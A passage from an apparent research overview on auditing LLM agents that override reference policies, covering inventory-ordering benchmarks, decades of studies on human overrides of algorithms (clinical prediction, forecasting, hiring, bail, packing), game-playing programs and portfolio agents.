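When demand followed regular cycles, the rule alone beat all three arrangements that included a language model, even though the rule's assumptions were false. The cycles repeat every 5, 10 or 25 periods under a lot of random variation, and the product description contains no clue to them. An agent that knows an assumption has failed therefore also needs a better forecast to justify departing from the rule.

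Dates and product descriptions, which the rule doesn't use, are more informative for clothing. For a swimwear product, Gemini predicted that sales would pick up in March because spring was beginning, and it identified November as the off-season. When delivery was immediate and the critical fractile was 0.50, the model's forecasts raised the rule's score on clothing from 0.433 to 0.642. With a four-week delay and the same fractile, no arrangement scored above 0.05. The sales data have been public since 2022, so the model may also have been trained on some of them.

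### Orders that never arrive

When orders disappear, the rule fails badly because it still counts them as stock on the way. If the promised delivery time is two periods, average demand is 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and the critical fractile is 0.80, the target is 336. After the shop loses four orders of 100, the rule counts 400 units that will never come. This is more than the target, so it stops ordering altogether.

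Something similar happened with an H&M strap top. In period 10, the rule recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units on the way. Gemini noticed that several shipments were at least four periods old, assumed they were lost, and counted 390 units. Since about 230 customers came each period, it ordered 210. An auditor could check this override against the delivery records within a minute.

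Across all cases with lost orders, the model with the rule's advice scored 0.385 and the rule alone 0.154. But on clothing with a critical fractile of 0.50, the rule scored 0.152, the model with advice 0.070 and the model alone 0.001. At that fractile, holding a unit for one period costs as much as the margin on a sale, so ordering too little does less harm than ordering too much. An agent that correctly infers that an order is missing can still lose money by ordering too much to replace it. With a critical fractile of 0.95, the model scored better alone (0.623) than with the advice (0.578), which suggests that it sometimes followed the rule when it should have overridden it.

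The 440 cases test many demand patterns but only two sequences of delivery times, which limits the evidence on lost orders. According to Liu and colleagues, all the artificial cases share one sequence, and all the clothing cases share the other. About 30% of orders disappear in each sequence.

### A model that overstocks regardless of cost

To test whether each arrangement responds to costs, Baek and colleagues also measured the share of periods that ended with stock left over. This share should rise with the critical fractile, because a higher fractile means that leftover stock costs less relative to a missed sale.

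| Share of periods with leftover stock | Fractile 0.50 | Fractile 0.80 | Fractile 0.95 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.470 | 0.527 | 0.597 | 0.127 |
| Rule with the model's forecasts | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.691 | 0.105 |
| Model with the rule's advice | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.741 | 0.069 |
| Model alone | 0.736 | 0.752 | 0.764 | 0.028 |

The shares can't match the critical fractiles exactly because deliveries take time, so Baek and colleagues ranked the arrangements by the range alone. The more control the model had over the order, the less the order responded to costs. Working alone, Gemini kept almost the same amount of stock whether the cost of holding a unit was equal to the margin on a sale or only a nineteenth of it.

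The model still earned more than the rule on average, so an audit of profit alone would have missed the problem. Grouping the results by cost reveals it. In the cases with artificial demand and a four-period delay, the rule and the model both averaged 0.78 at a critical fractile of 0.95. At 0.50, the rule averaged 0.27 and the model 0.05. A company that tested the agent only on products that are cheap to store would overestimate how well it orders products that are expensive to store.

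The other two models also responded less than the rule did. When deciding alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had a range of 0.037 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had one of 0.078. GPT-5 Mini kept much less stock than Gemini, with leftovers in 54% to 58% of periods, so a moderate stock level doesn't show that an agent is weighing the costs. Rerunning each agent with a different holding charge, as in the metamorphic tests described earlier, would reveal the fault in all three.

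### How much a better rule would have changed

Much of the model's advantage came from weaknesses in this particular rule. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that standard statistical methods could let the rule detect shifts in demand, though each pattern would need its own method. Liu and colleagues at the retailer JD.com tested a stronger conventional program on the same cases. It gives recent sales more weight, tracks expected stock each period, and estimates how often orders disappear. The program scored 0.618 without any language model, compared with 0.538 for the best arrangement in Baek and colleagues' study.

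Even a fixed target stock level, chosen with hindsight for each case, would have scored 0.589. No real shop has that hindsight, but the result shows that the published agents missed a lot of potential profit.

The comparison somewhat favours the newer program, whose developers saw some overall test results while designing it. The program also uses the benchmark's accounts to detect lost orders one period later, whereas Baek and colleagues' rule kept counting them as stock in transit.

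Liu and colleagues then let a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adjust each order from their complete system within limits. On a sample of 124 cases, the adjustments clearly helped only for clothing with lost orders, where they raised the score by 0.010. For clothing with a four-week delay, they lowered it by 0.030. The complete system already included seasonal sales curves that the same model had drawn in advance from each product's description, and these curves raised the scores on clothing by about 0.018.

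If an agent repeatedly beats the rule for the same reason, such as a missing delivery, the auditor should revise the rule to account for it. The agent will then depart from the rule less often, and its remaining departures will be harder to justify.

### When people corrected the model

Baek and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each was to play three games, one under each of three arrangements, although some did not finish. In the first, the participant saw the rule's recommendation and chose the order. In the second, the participant also saw the model's recommendation and its reasons. In the third, the model chose the orders, and the participant could send it written guidance every four periods.

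| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person with the rule's advice | 0.466 |
| Model with the rule's advice | 0.482 |
| Model, with guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person with advice from the rule and the model | 0.534 |

People did best when they made the final decision and could read the model's reasons. After adjusting for differences between participants and games, this arrangement scored 0.068 higher than giving people only the rule's advice, and 0.072 higher than letting them only guide the model. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

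When people intervened depended on the product. With swimwear, they often changed the order just after a jump in demand. With a blazer, they ordered less than the model in summer and more as autumn approached. With a pair of trousers, a quarter of the orders never arrived, and the model didn't always detect this. Participants ordered well above its recommendation in the later periods, and one who could only send guidance told the model to "ignore the in-transit inventory". The model made the same kinds of correction to the rule, so a person reviewing an agent's orders can help even without special knowledge by catching what the agent missed on that occasion.

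Baek and colleagues wanted to know whether individuals benefited, or whether weak players copied the model while strong ones ignored it. Nobody played the same game under two arrangements, so the researchers compared the distribution of scores between groups. They estimate that at least 60% of people playing the swimwear game did better with the model's advice than either they or the model would have done alone. The estimates are at least 30% for the blazer and 36% for the trousers. But the method uses the largest gap between two distributions, and only about 20 people played each game under each arrangement. Two groups of that size would typically show a gap of 15 to 20 percentage points even if the advice made no difference, so the evidence is convincing only for the swimwear.

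### Ordering biases in other experiments

Psychologists and economists have studied poor ordering in people for decades, and researchers now look for the same habits in LLM agents. In the one-period experiment described earlier, GPT-4 reduced its order by only 7 when the margin fell, while the ideal reduction was 150. *Large Language Newsvendor* compares the models with people who faced the same problem in an older study. Their orders averaged 177 with a high margin and 134 with a low one, a reduction of 43.

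The researchers conclude that such biases persist even when the model is given the formula for the best order. Their figures support this mainly for the smallest model. When the models had the formula and demand ranged from 901 to 1,200, GPT-4 averaged 13 units below the best order with a high margin and 5 above it with a low margin. GPT-4o was within about one unit in both cases, while LLaMA-8B ordered 123 units too few with a high margin, partly because it miscalculated the critical fractile.

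*AIM-Bench* measures the pull towards average demand with an anchoring factor α:

order = mean demand + (1 − α) × (best order − mean demand)

If α is 0, the agent places the best order, and if α is 1, it orders average demand regardless of the costs. In one test with a high margin, GPT-4.1 had an α of 0.405. With average demand of 150 and a best order of 225, that would mean ordering about 195. DeepSeek-V3's α was 1.375, which would mean ordering about 122, below average demand even though the best order is above it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring on average demand. A prompt that asked for more careful reflection lowered Qwen-2.5's α from 0.70 to 0.255.

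The two studies reached different results on demand chasing, which means ordering more after a busy day and less after a quiet one even when one day's demand doesn't predict the next. AIM-Bench found little of it. *Large Language Newsvendor* found more than in people. When demand was uniformly distributed, GPT-4o moved its order towards the last demand figure after the largest misses in 83% to 100% of cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. The studies tested different models and used different measures. AIM-Bench correlates each order with the previous day's demand. *Large Language Newsvendor* checks whether the order moves towards that demand, which also happens when an agent orders at random around a fixed average, because an unusually low order tends to be followed by a higher one. Random variation probably can't explain a rate near 100%, but an auditor should use the correlation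 or test the agent in the same situation with different recent sales.

#### Orders along a supply chain

An agent that orders well for one period may do badly in a supply chain. In the beer game, a classic management exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next level up and wait for delivery. Orders usually vary more at each step away from the customers, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. AIM-Bench divides the standard deviation of orders at one level by that at the level below, so a ratio above 1 means the variation grows. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the best model in the one-period problem, had the highest ratios, 19 and 29.

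One cause is forgetting what is already on order. A wholesaler who needs 100 cases and has 60 on the way should order 40, but one who overlooks the 60 orders 100. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), earlier experiments found this mistake in people and LLM agents. In AIM-Bench, telling agents about their partners' situation reduced one of Qwen-2.5's ratios from 13.8 to 4.5. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, apparently because it copied its partners' actions, so steady orders do not prove that an agent is making good decisions.

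*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that agents' orders can differ between runs of the beer game even when demand and stock are the same. An auditor who sees only one run therefore can't tell how much of the bullwhip effect comes from a lasting bias and how much from chance.

AIM-Bench also compares each order with the best one in hindsight. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-2.5 both ran out of stock in about 25% of periods, but GPT-4.1's orders were closer to the best ones. Its average cost was also about half of Qwen-2.5's (332 compared with 649), so cost would have distinguished the two models too. A weakness of the distance measure is that ordering perfectly requires knowing future demand.

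### Noticing a disruption and responding to it

The main InventoryBench results come from small, fast models, and newer ones may behave differently. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four newer models in July 2026. Each managed an electronics importer's stock through 50 simulated 26-week histories with hidden problems, such as a blocked port or a failing supplier. Every week the model received noisy warning signs, placed an order and explained it in writing. A second model listed the problems named in each explanation without seeing which ones were real, and Deb and Krishnan compared these lists with the simulation's hidden record.

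Deb and Krishnan used two reference policies. The first is a base-stock rule that ignores the warning signs. The second is a program that receives the same information as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden problem, and chooses the cheapest of several responses in simulation. The skill score places the agent between them:

skill = (rule's cost − agent's cost) / (rule's cost − program's cost)

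In one history, costs were $9,101 under the rule, $6,932 under the program and $8,539 under Claude Sonnet 5, so Claude's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the agent's decisions cost more than the rule's.

| Model | Disruptions named | Average skill | Histories in which it beat the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
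| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models usually named a problem within a week, but two of them then spent more than a rule that ignored every warning. The program has an advantage over the agents because it knows the true probability of each disruption, but this can't explain the negative scores because the rule has no such advantage. Each model played each history only once. Deb and Krishnan excluded calm histories in which the two references cost about the same, so the results apply to periods of trouble.

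Claude mistakenly ordered too little in the history above. It recognised that the port was congested, but it counted 104 units stuck behind the congestion as available stock and stopped ordering by sea. The importer ended with four weeks of empty shelves. The program kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure. It identified the closure, then locked in its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered another 80. At the time, 117 units were already on the way and customers bought only about 20 a week. An auditor who checked only the stated reason would have approved the decision, because the canal had closed.

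## What happens when people override algorithms

Clinicians, sales planners, judges and warehouse workers were overriding algorithms long before language models existed, and researchers have compared human decisions with algorithmic ones for more than seventy years. These comparisons show which features of an override predict that it is right.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that its designer probably never saw one in the data.

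Meehl therefore accepted that exceptions exist, but he thought clinicians saw too many of them. A broken leg is an unusually good reason for an override because anyone can confirm it with an X-ray and it almost settles what will happen. A clinician's impression that a patient is improving has neither advantage.

Suppose the formula is right on 90% of evenings, and the man has a broken leg on five evenings out of 1,000. An observer overrides the formula on those five and on 40 others because the man seemed tired or had quarrelled with a friend. If tiredness and quarrels make no difference, the observer corrects about nine wrong predictions and makes about 36 correct ones wrong.

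Overriding a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only if the formula is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. If the formula starts with a 10% chance of error, the new fact has to be more than nine times as common on evenings when the formula fails as on evenings when it succeeds. The café's threshold was lower, about 24%, because one of its two possible mistakes cost more than the other.

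Some psychologists rejected the comparison. Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. But someone who predicts that all of them will reoffend will be right 80% of the time, and a clinician who studies each one has to be right more often than that to do better.

Clinicians seldom predict substantially better than formulas. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, so extra information didn't necessarily help them.

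Most of those studies compared a formula with a clinician working alone. Dawes, Faust and Meehl, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), also considered clinicians who saw the formula's answer and could change it, and concluded that these clinicians spoiled more predictions than they corrected. They thought clinicians might beat the formula by overriding it less often, but few studies had tested this.

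Prisons and probation services have since tested overrides on a larger scale, because their staff can usually change the risk category a scoring tool assigns to an offender. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent et al., 2022) cites several studies which found that such changes made a widely used tool for young offenders less predictive. Canada's prison service had a similar result with its own ratings, and in *Reintegration potential ratings* (2014) it considered requiring staff to justify each override.

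### Small and large changes to sales forecasts

Sales planners have better reasons than most clinicians to override a formula, since they often know about a promotion or a lost customer that isn't in the sales history. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) studied planners at a food company, a drug company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software forecast sales of every product and planners could adjust the forecasts. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes the study's data, which include the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for about 66,000 cases.

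The three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. On average, the adjustments reduced the error, measured as a percentage of actual sales, by only 3.6 percentage points. This average includes both useful and harmful adjustments, and two features helped to tell them apart.

The largest adjustments to forecasts tended to improve accuracy most, while the smallest made little difference and sometimes did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes take nerve, because senior managers will notice if they go wrong, so planners make them only for a very good reason. Planners seemed to make some small changes just to show that they were doing their job. A consultant reported that people in review meetings adjusted more of the forecasts they discussed early on, before they got tired.

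A small departure is also rarely worth an auditor's time. For the café, the best order has an expected cost of 28, and any order from 107 to 127 rolls adds less than 4 to that.

The direction of an adjustment also mattered. Reductions helped much more than increases, and more than a third of the increases should have been reductions. If the manufacturers had banned increases and kept the reductions, the adjustments would have cut the error by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, especially about promotions. A company can't ban all increases, though, because some promotions work.

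The planners could usually give reasons for their changes, but people can find a reason for almost anything. Fildes and Goodwin repeat a story from the day in 2003 when Saddam Hussein's capture was reported. US government bonds rose, then fell half an hour later, and a news channel gave the capture as the reason for both movements. A record of reasons is useful only if somebody later checks them against what happened, and none of the four companies did this effectively.

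At the retailer, planners' increases to the forecasts raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the planners often wanted enough stock for all but the busiest weeks, and might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 to get it. In effect, they were estimating a critical fractile by judgment, while the researchers scored them as if they were forecasting average sales. Their method still had faults, since nobody had worked out how often the shops should run out of stock or told other managers what the "forecast" meant.

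*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) repeated the analysis with about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Reductions, particularly large ones, again did better than increases. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Yet correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them, so the planners' judgement was worth keeping with that correction.

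### Merchants with and without the last word

Better forecasts don't always bring higher profits. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment that measured profits directly at a chain of car-parts shops. A tool identified products to remove from particular shops, and the chain's merchants could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the chain randomly selected 15% of the shops to follow the tool and let the merchants decide for the rest.

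The merchants' overrides reduced profits by 5.77% overall. They raised profits for products whose sales were still growing but lowered them for mature and declining products, so the overall figure does not describe either group well.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast, but an algorithm still turned the forecast into a stocking decision. This time, the merchants' changes raised profits by 4.92% on average. The two experiments covered different decisions and products, so their opposite results don't prove that people should edit forecasts instead of orders. But they had similar results for growing products. In the forecast experiment, the merchants' changes cut the average squared forecast error by about 60% for growing products and hardly changed it for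 established ones.

An algorithm has little history for a growing product, while a merchant may know why people have started to buy it. Growing products made up only 3% of the total, though. The fifth of products that earned the most accounted for 97% of the net benefit, and the merchants' changes reduced profits in part of the lower half. The merchants changed forecasts for about 80% of established products, whether these earned a lot or a little, so an auditor couldn't have told from the frequency of overrides where they were useful.

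#### How much of an adjustment has to be right

Kesavan and colleagues also show why a merchant with real information can make a forecast worse. Let ε be the algorithm's forecast minus actual demand, and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

The adjustment adds its own variance, var(η), so it reduces the total only if

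cov(ε, η) < −½ × var(η)

More than half of a typical adjustment has to be justified for it to improve the forecast. Suppose a merchant hears about a promotion and raises a forecast by 40, but the promotion adds only 15 sales. The merchant was right that the promotion would increase sales, but the forecast is now 25 too high, when it would have been 15 too low without the adjustment.

In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and cov(ε, η) was −2,065, so −cov(ε, η)/var(η) was about 0.87. For every unit a merchant moved the forecast, demand differed from the algorithm's forecast by about 0.87 units in the same direction. This ratio is well above the threshold of one half.

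An auditor can calculate the same ratio for an agent that adjusts forecasts. If the ratio is 0.9, the adjustments need little correction. A ratio of 0.4 means the agent has useful information but overreacts to it, so the company should apply only 40% of each adjustment. A ratio of zero means the adjustments contain no useful information. The ratio does not measure constant bias, such as adding 10 to every forecast, so the auditor should remove that separately.

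### When only one outcome is visible

Calculating the ratio requires knowing how wrong the algorithm's forecast would have been. This is possible for demand forecasts because the same customers come whatever the planner predicts. With most decisions, people see only the outcome of the action they chose. A company never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. If people who override the algorithm look only at their successes, almost any override can seem justified.

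#### Hiring

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendation but could hire someone else. The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer.

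The researchers compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from and found that those who more often overrode the test hired people who left sooner. If managers had overridden the test because they knew something about the applicants, these hires should have stayed at least as long as the others. The researchers conclude that managers often overrode the test because of bias or mistakes.

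This comparison doesn't require guessing how each rejected applicant would have done, but it assumes the applicant pools are similar in ways the test doesn't measure. It also describes the average manager who overrides often, so some individual overrides may have been excellent.

#### Bail

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. An algorithm made a recommendation, which the judge could override. Whether a defendant would commit misconduct on release can be observed only if the judge releases them.

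Researchers can get around this problem by comparing judges who receive similar cases but differ in strictness. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and six of them commit misconduct. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 do. If the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge did, the additional 30 defendants account for nine cases of misconduct. Their risk is therefore about 30%, even though the strict judge never released anyone like them. The estimate is less reliable if the two judges disagree about who is dangerous.

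Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events. An average across all judges would have justified ending all overrides, including those by the judges who beat the algorithm.

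#### Packing

In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which box to use for an order and how to pack it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this increased packing time. Some workers had information the algorithm lacked and had a better solution, while others took a larger box to avoid a complicated arrangement.

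The researchers wrote a new algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to switch to a larger box and changes its recommendation for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the packages the new algorithm targeted, the rate of switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The old algorithm treated packing as a problem of volume and ignored the effort of fitting items into a tight box. Many of the workers' departures from its recommendations were therefore useful evidence about the algorithm, even when they slowed the work.

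#### What an auditor can do with an agent

The table compares these ways of dealing with missing outcomes.

| Decision | What nobody sees | How researchers dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | Little, since sales follow either way | Scored both forecasts against the same sales |
| Products in shops | Profit in that shop under the other decision | Chose shops at random to follow the tool |
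| Hiring | How rejected applicants would have worked out | Compared managers with similar applicants |
| Bail | What detained defendants would have done | Compared judges with similar cases |
| Packing | How long the other instructions would have taken | Assigned orders to algorithms at random |

An auditor can rerun an LLM agent's decision with a message removed, as in the earlier test with the café's promotion email. A judge who has read that a defendant threatened a witness can't forget it and decide the case again, so researchers have to infer the effect of the threat from other cases and other judges.

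But rerunning the agent only shows why it ordered 150 rolls. To find out whether 150 was a good order, the auditor still needs the number of customers who came, a realistic simulation or an experiment like the one with the car-parts shops. A café chain could run such an experiment cheaply. When the agent proposes an order that departs from the rule, the chain could use the rule's figure instead in a random 15% of cases. After a few months, it could compare profits from the two groups. It would have to record every proposed departure, including those it replaced.

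### Scoring people against perfect play

Computers have calculated the result of perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left, working backwards from all the checkmates. The player to move wins if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and loses if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The remaining positions are draws. The resulting tables give the value of every legal move, so no outcomes are missing, even for moves that nobody played.

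In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan used these tables to study moves from millions of recorded games. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. For each position, they also calculated the share of legal moves that were blunders. If 15 of 20 legal moves are blunders, the share is 75%, which is also how often a player choosing at random would blunder.

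The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. A raw error rate therefore mixes a player's skill with the difficulty of the positions that player faced.

The same problem can distort a comparison between agents. Suppose agent A makes costly mistakes on 5% of easy orders and 20% of hard ones, and agent B on 6% and 25%. Agent A is better at both. But if 90% of A's orders are hard and 90% of B's are easy, A's overall error rate is 18.5% and B's is 7.9%. An auditor should compare them on the same cases, or at least on cases of similar difficulty. For small inventory problems, an exact optimum can serve the same purpose as the chess tables.

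Even perfect chess endgame tables are calculated for a perfect opponent. In a drawn position, they give the same value to a dull move and to a trap that most people would fall into, so a player who wants to beat a particular person may have good reason to prefer the trap. A win in the tables may also be only a draw in an actual game. In the 1980s, Ken Thompson's tables showed that two bishops usually beat a lone knight, where experts had thought a good defender could hold a draw. But some of these wins take more than 50 moves without a capture, which lets a player claim a draw under the usual rules.

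### Moves that experts called mistakes

The bishops' case shows that expert opinion can be a poor standard for judging decisions, and backgammon provides another example. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned the game by playing against itself. After certain opening rolls, most experts left a piece exposed on a valuable point and hoped to protect it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead advanced a piece from the other end of the board. When people tested both moves by playing out the game thousands of times with random dice, the program's move did better, and strong players changed their openings.

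In the best-known case, DeepMind's AlphaGo was playing Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In the second game, it made a move that at least one professional commentator thought was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human expert would play it. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move.

An auditor who used expert play as the reference policy would have recorded an enormous departure, but the size of a departure does not show whether the move was good. In the fourth game, Lee played a good move that AlphaGo's model of human play had also given a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Most moves that experts would almost never play are bad, but people don't remember them.

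The evidence for the backgammon openings is stronger than the evidence for the Go move. A single win can't show that one move among more than a hundred was good, while thousands of repeated games compare the two openings directly. But if the program under test also chooses the later moves in those games, its blind spots can affect the result. The chess tables avoid this problem because they cover every reply.

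### Which lessons carry over to LLM agents

Meehl's test still works well. The missing shipments in the inventory experiments resemble a broken leg, because a delivery record could confirm them and they made the rule's stock figure plainly wrong. Gemini's belief that three busy periods meant a lasting rise in demand was more like the observer's impression that the man was tired, or the stories planners tell about random swings in sales.

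The finding about growing products probably applies to language model agents too, because it depends mainly on information the algorithm lacks, such as information about the swimwear season in the inventory experiments. For products with long, stable histories, an auditor should require stronger evidence before accepting a departure from the algorithm's recommendation.

The size of an override is a less reliable guide to its quality when the override comes from an agent rather than a human planner. A planner who doubles a forecast risks embarrassment in front of a manager, and so needs a good reason. An LLM agent faces no such risk unless its designers build in an equivalent. In STOCKTAKE, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a large override in response to the canal closure, and the override was wrong even though the reason for it was true. An auditor should check whether an agent's large overrides have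 done better than its small ones before treating size as a good sign.

An auditor also cannot assume that increases are worse than reductions, and needs to measure each agent separately. Gemini tended to overstock, much as the optimistic planners would have, but GPT-4 ordered too little when the margin was high.

Canada's prison service considered requiring written justifications for overrides. Such a requirement works partly because writing a justification takes effort, but a language model can easily write a persuasive paragraph for any order. The requirement is still worthwhile if the agent has to name a checkable fact, such as a shipment number or a promotion's start date, and estimate how much it changes demand. The auditor can then check both the fact and the estimate.

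The bail study suggests giving more freedom to decision-makers with good records. For agents, that record has to be kept separately for each combination of model, prompt and tools. A chain that uses one agent everywhere can also make the same mistake in every shop at once, whereas the errors of 24 merchants partly cancel out.

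## Trading and portfolio decisions

If an investor trades too little to move prices, an auditor can use market prices to calculate what any other portfolio would have earned on the same days. This comparison isn't possible in hiring, because a firm never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The hard part of auditing a trading agent is separating skill from luck, because most of its return usually comes from market movements while it was invested.

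### The usual reference policies

The simplest reference is buy and hold, which buys an asset or an index fund on the first day and keeps it. The equal-weight portfolio, or 1/N, splits the money equally among N assets and trades from time to time to restore the equal split. Neither policy needs a forecast.

Mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz developed in the 1950s, does need one. It chooses the weights w that maximise

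w·μ − (γ/2) × w·Σw

Here μ lists the expected return of each asset, Σ holds their variances and covariances, and γ measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. With exact inputs, no other portfolio would score higher. In practice the investor has to estimate μ and Σ from past prices, which means estimating 5,049 values for 99 assets.

Small errors in these estimates can cause large errors in the weights. Suppose two stocks both have a true expected return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.9. The best split is half and half. For an investor with a γ of 5, the optimizer sets

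weight of first stock = 0.5 + 25 × (estimated return of first − estimated return of second)

With ten years of data, the typical error in that difference is about 2.8 percentage points. An error that large makes the optimizer put 121% of the money into one stock and sell the other short. The investor takes on extra risk with no extra expected return, which is as bad as losing 1% a year under the optimizer's own formula. This is another example of the optimizer's curse, because the optimizer favours whichever stock had the luckier decade.

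DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared a range of optimized portfolios with 1/N, which splits money equally among N assets. None of the optimized portfolios consistently beat 1/N on later data, as Wu, Cai and Wang (2026) note in *MemTrial*. DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that, with 25 assets, the basic optimizer would need about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N. An auditor who used that optimizer as the reference could record a sensible decision to spread money evenly as an enormous departure.

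Other references measure how well an agent carries out a large order. A fund that sells a million shares at once pushes the price down, but if it sells slowly, the price may fall before it finishes. The most common benchmark is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total money paid for a stock during the day divided by the number of shares traded. If 300 shares trade at $10.00 and 100 at $10.40, the VWAP is $10.10, and an agent that bought at an average of $10.06 did 4 cents per share better. The comparison means little when the agent accounts for most of the day's trading, because its trades then largely determine the average.

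Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss proposed a selling schedule in 2000 that balances the two dangers by minimising

expected cost + λ × variance of cost

If λ is zero, the fund sells in equal slices. With a higher λ, it sells more at the start and might have 32% of the shares left at the halfway point instead of 50%. The schedule depends on estimates of the stock's volatility and of how far each sale moves the price, so errors in those estimates can also make it worse. Most of the experiments below fill simulated orders at a market price, so they test what agents buy, not how well the agents execute large orders.

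### How far agents moved from equal weights

Wu and colleagues tested LLM agents on several real market datasets. In the largest, PortBench, an agent divided money among 99 assets once a month for 20 months in 2023 and 2024. Every decision started from equal weights, and the agent paid 0.15% of the amount it traded. The hypothetical investors also capped their holdings of risky assets, so even the equal-weight (1/N) reference had to trade a little. The main results come from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025.

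Wu and colleagues measure the distance from equal weights by adding up the changes in all the weights. Moving 10% of the money from bonds to shares counts as 0.2, because one weight falls by 0.1 and another rises by 0.1. The reference's distance averaged 0.17, while the agents' averaged between 1.0 and 1.2, which means the agents moved more than half of the money each month.

The score is the return minus trading costs and a penalty for risk, which is the same (γ/2) × variance as in mean-variance optimization.

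| Percent per month | 1/N | Agent without memory | Agent with four past decisions | Average of eight drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return before costs | 2.25 | 2.12 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| Trading costs | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Risk penalty | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Score | 2.02 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.62 |

Even without trading costs, the agents would have trailed 1/N by 0.17 to 0.27 points a month, because their portfolios earned slightly less and fluctuated more. When the prompt showed the prices of only eight of the 99 assets, they trailed by 0.68 to 0.81 points, again without trading costs.

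Costs mattered more in a second test, where agents traded four stocks every day. The agent without memory earned 11.53 hundredths of a percent a day before costs, slightly more than the 11.44 earned by the equal-weight reference. But it paid 2.16 in trading costs, compared with 0.11 for the reference.

With only 20 months of data, none of the PortBench differences in the table is statistically significant. The lead of 1/N also depends on November 2024, when the cryptocurrencies in the benchmark rose by 129%. Without that month, the agent with four past decisions is slightly ahead.

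In a third test, with five asset classes, the agent without memory beat 1/N. It led by 0.08 points a month before June 2024, when the model's training data end, and trailed by about the same amount afterwards. The change could be due to chance, but the model was also able to recall some of the earlier returns when Wu and colleagues asked for them.

### Testing when to leave the reference

Many trading agents keep notes on past decisions and trust a note more if the trades that used it made money. In a rising market, this makes almost every note look good. In Wu and colleagues' data, the credit a note earned this way correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the score of the equal-weight portfolio, and hardly at all with what the note itself had changed.

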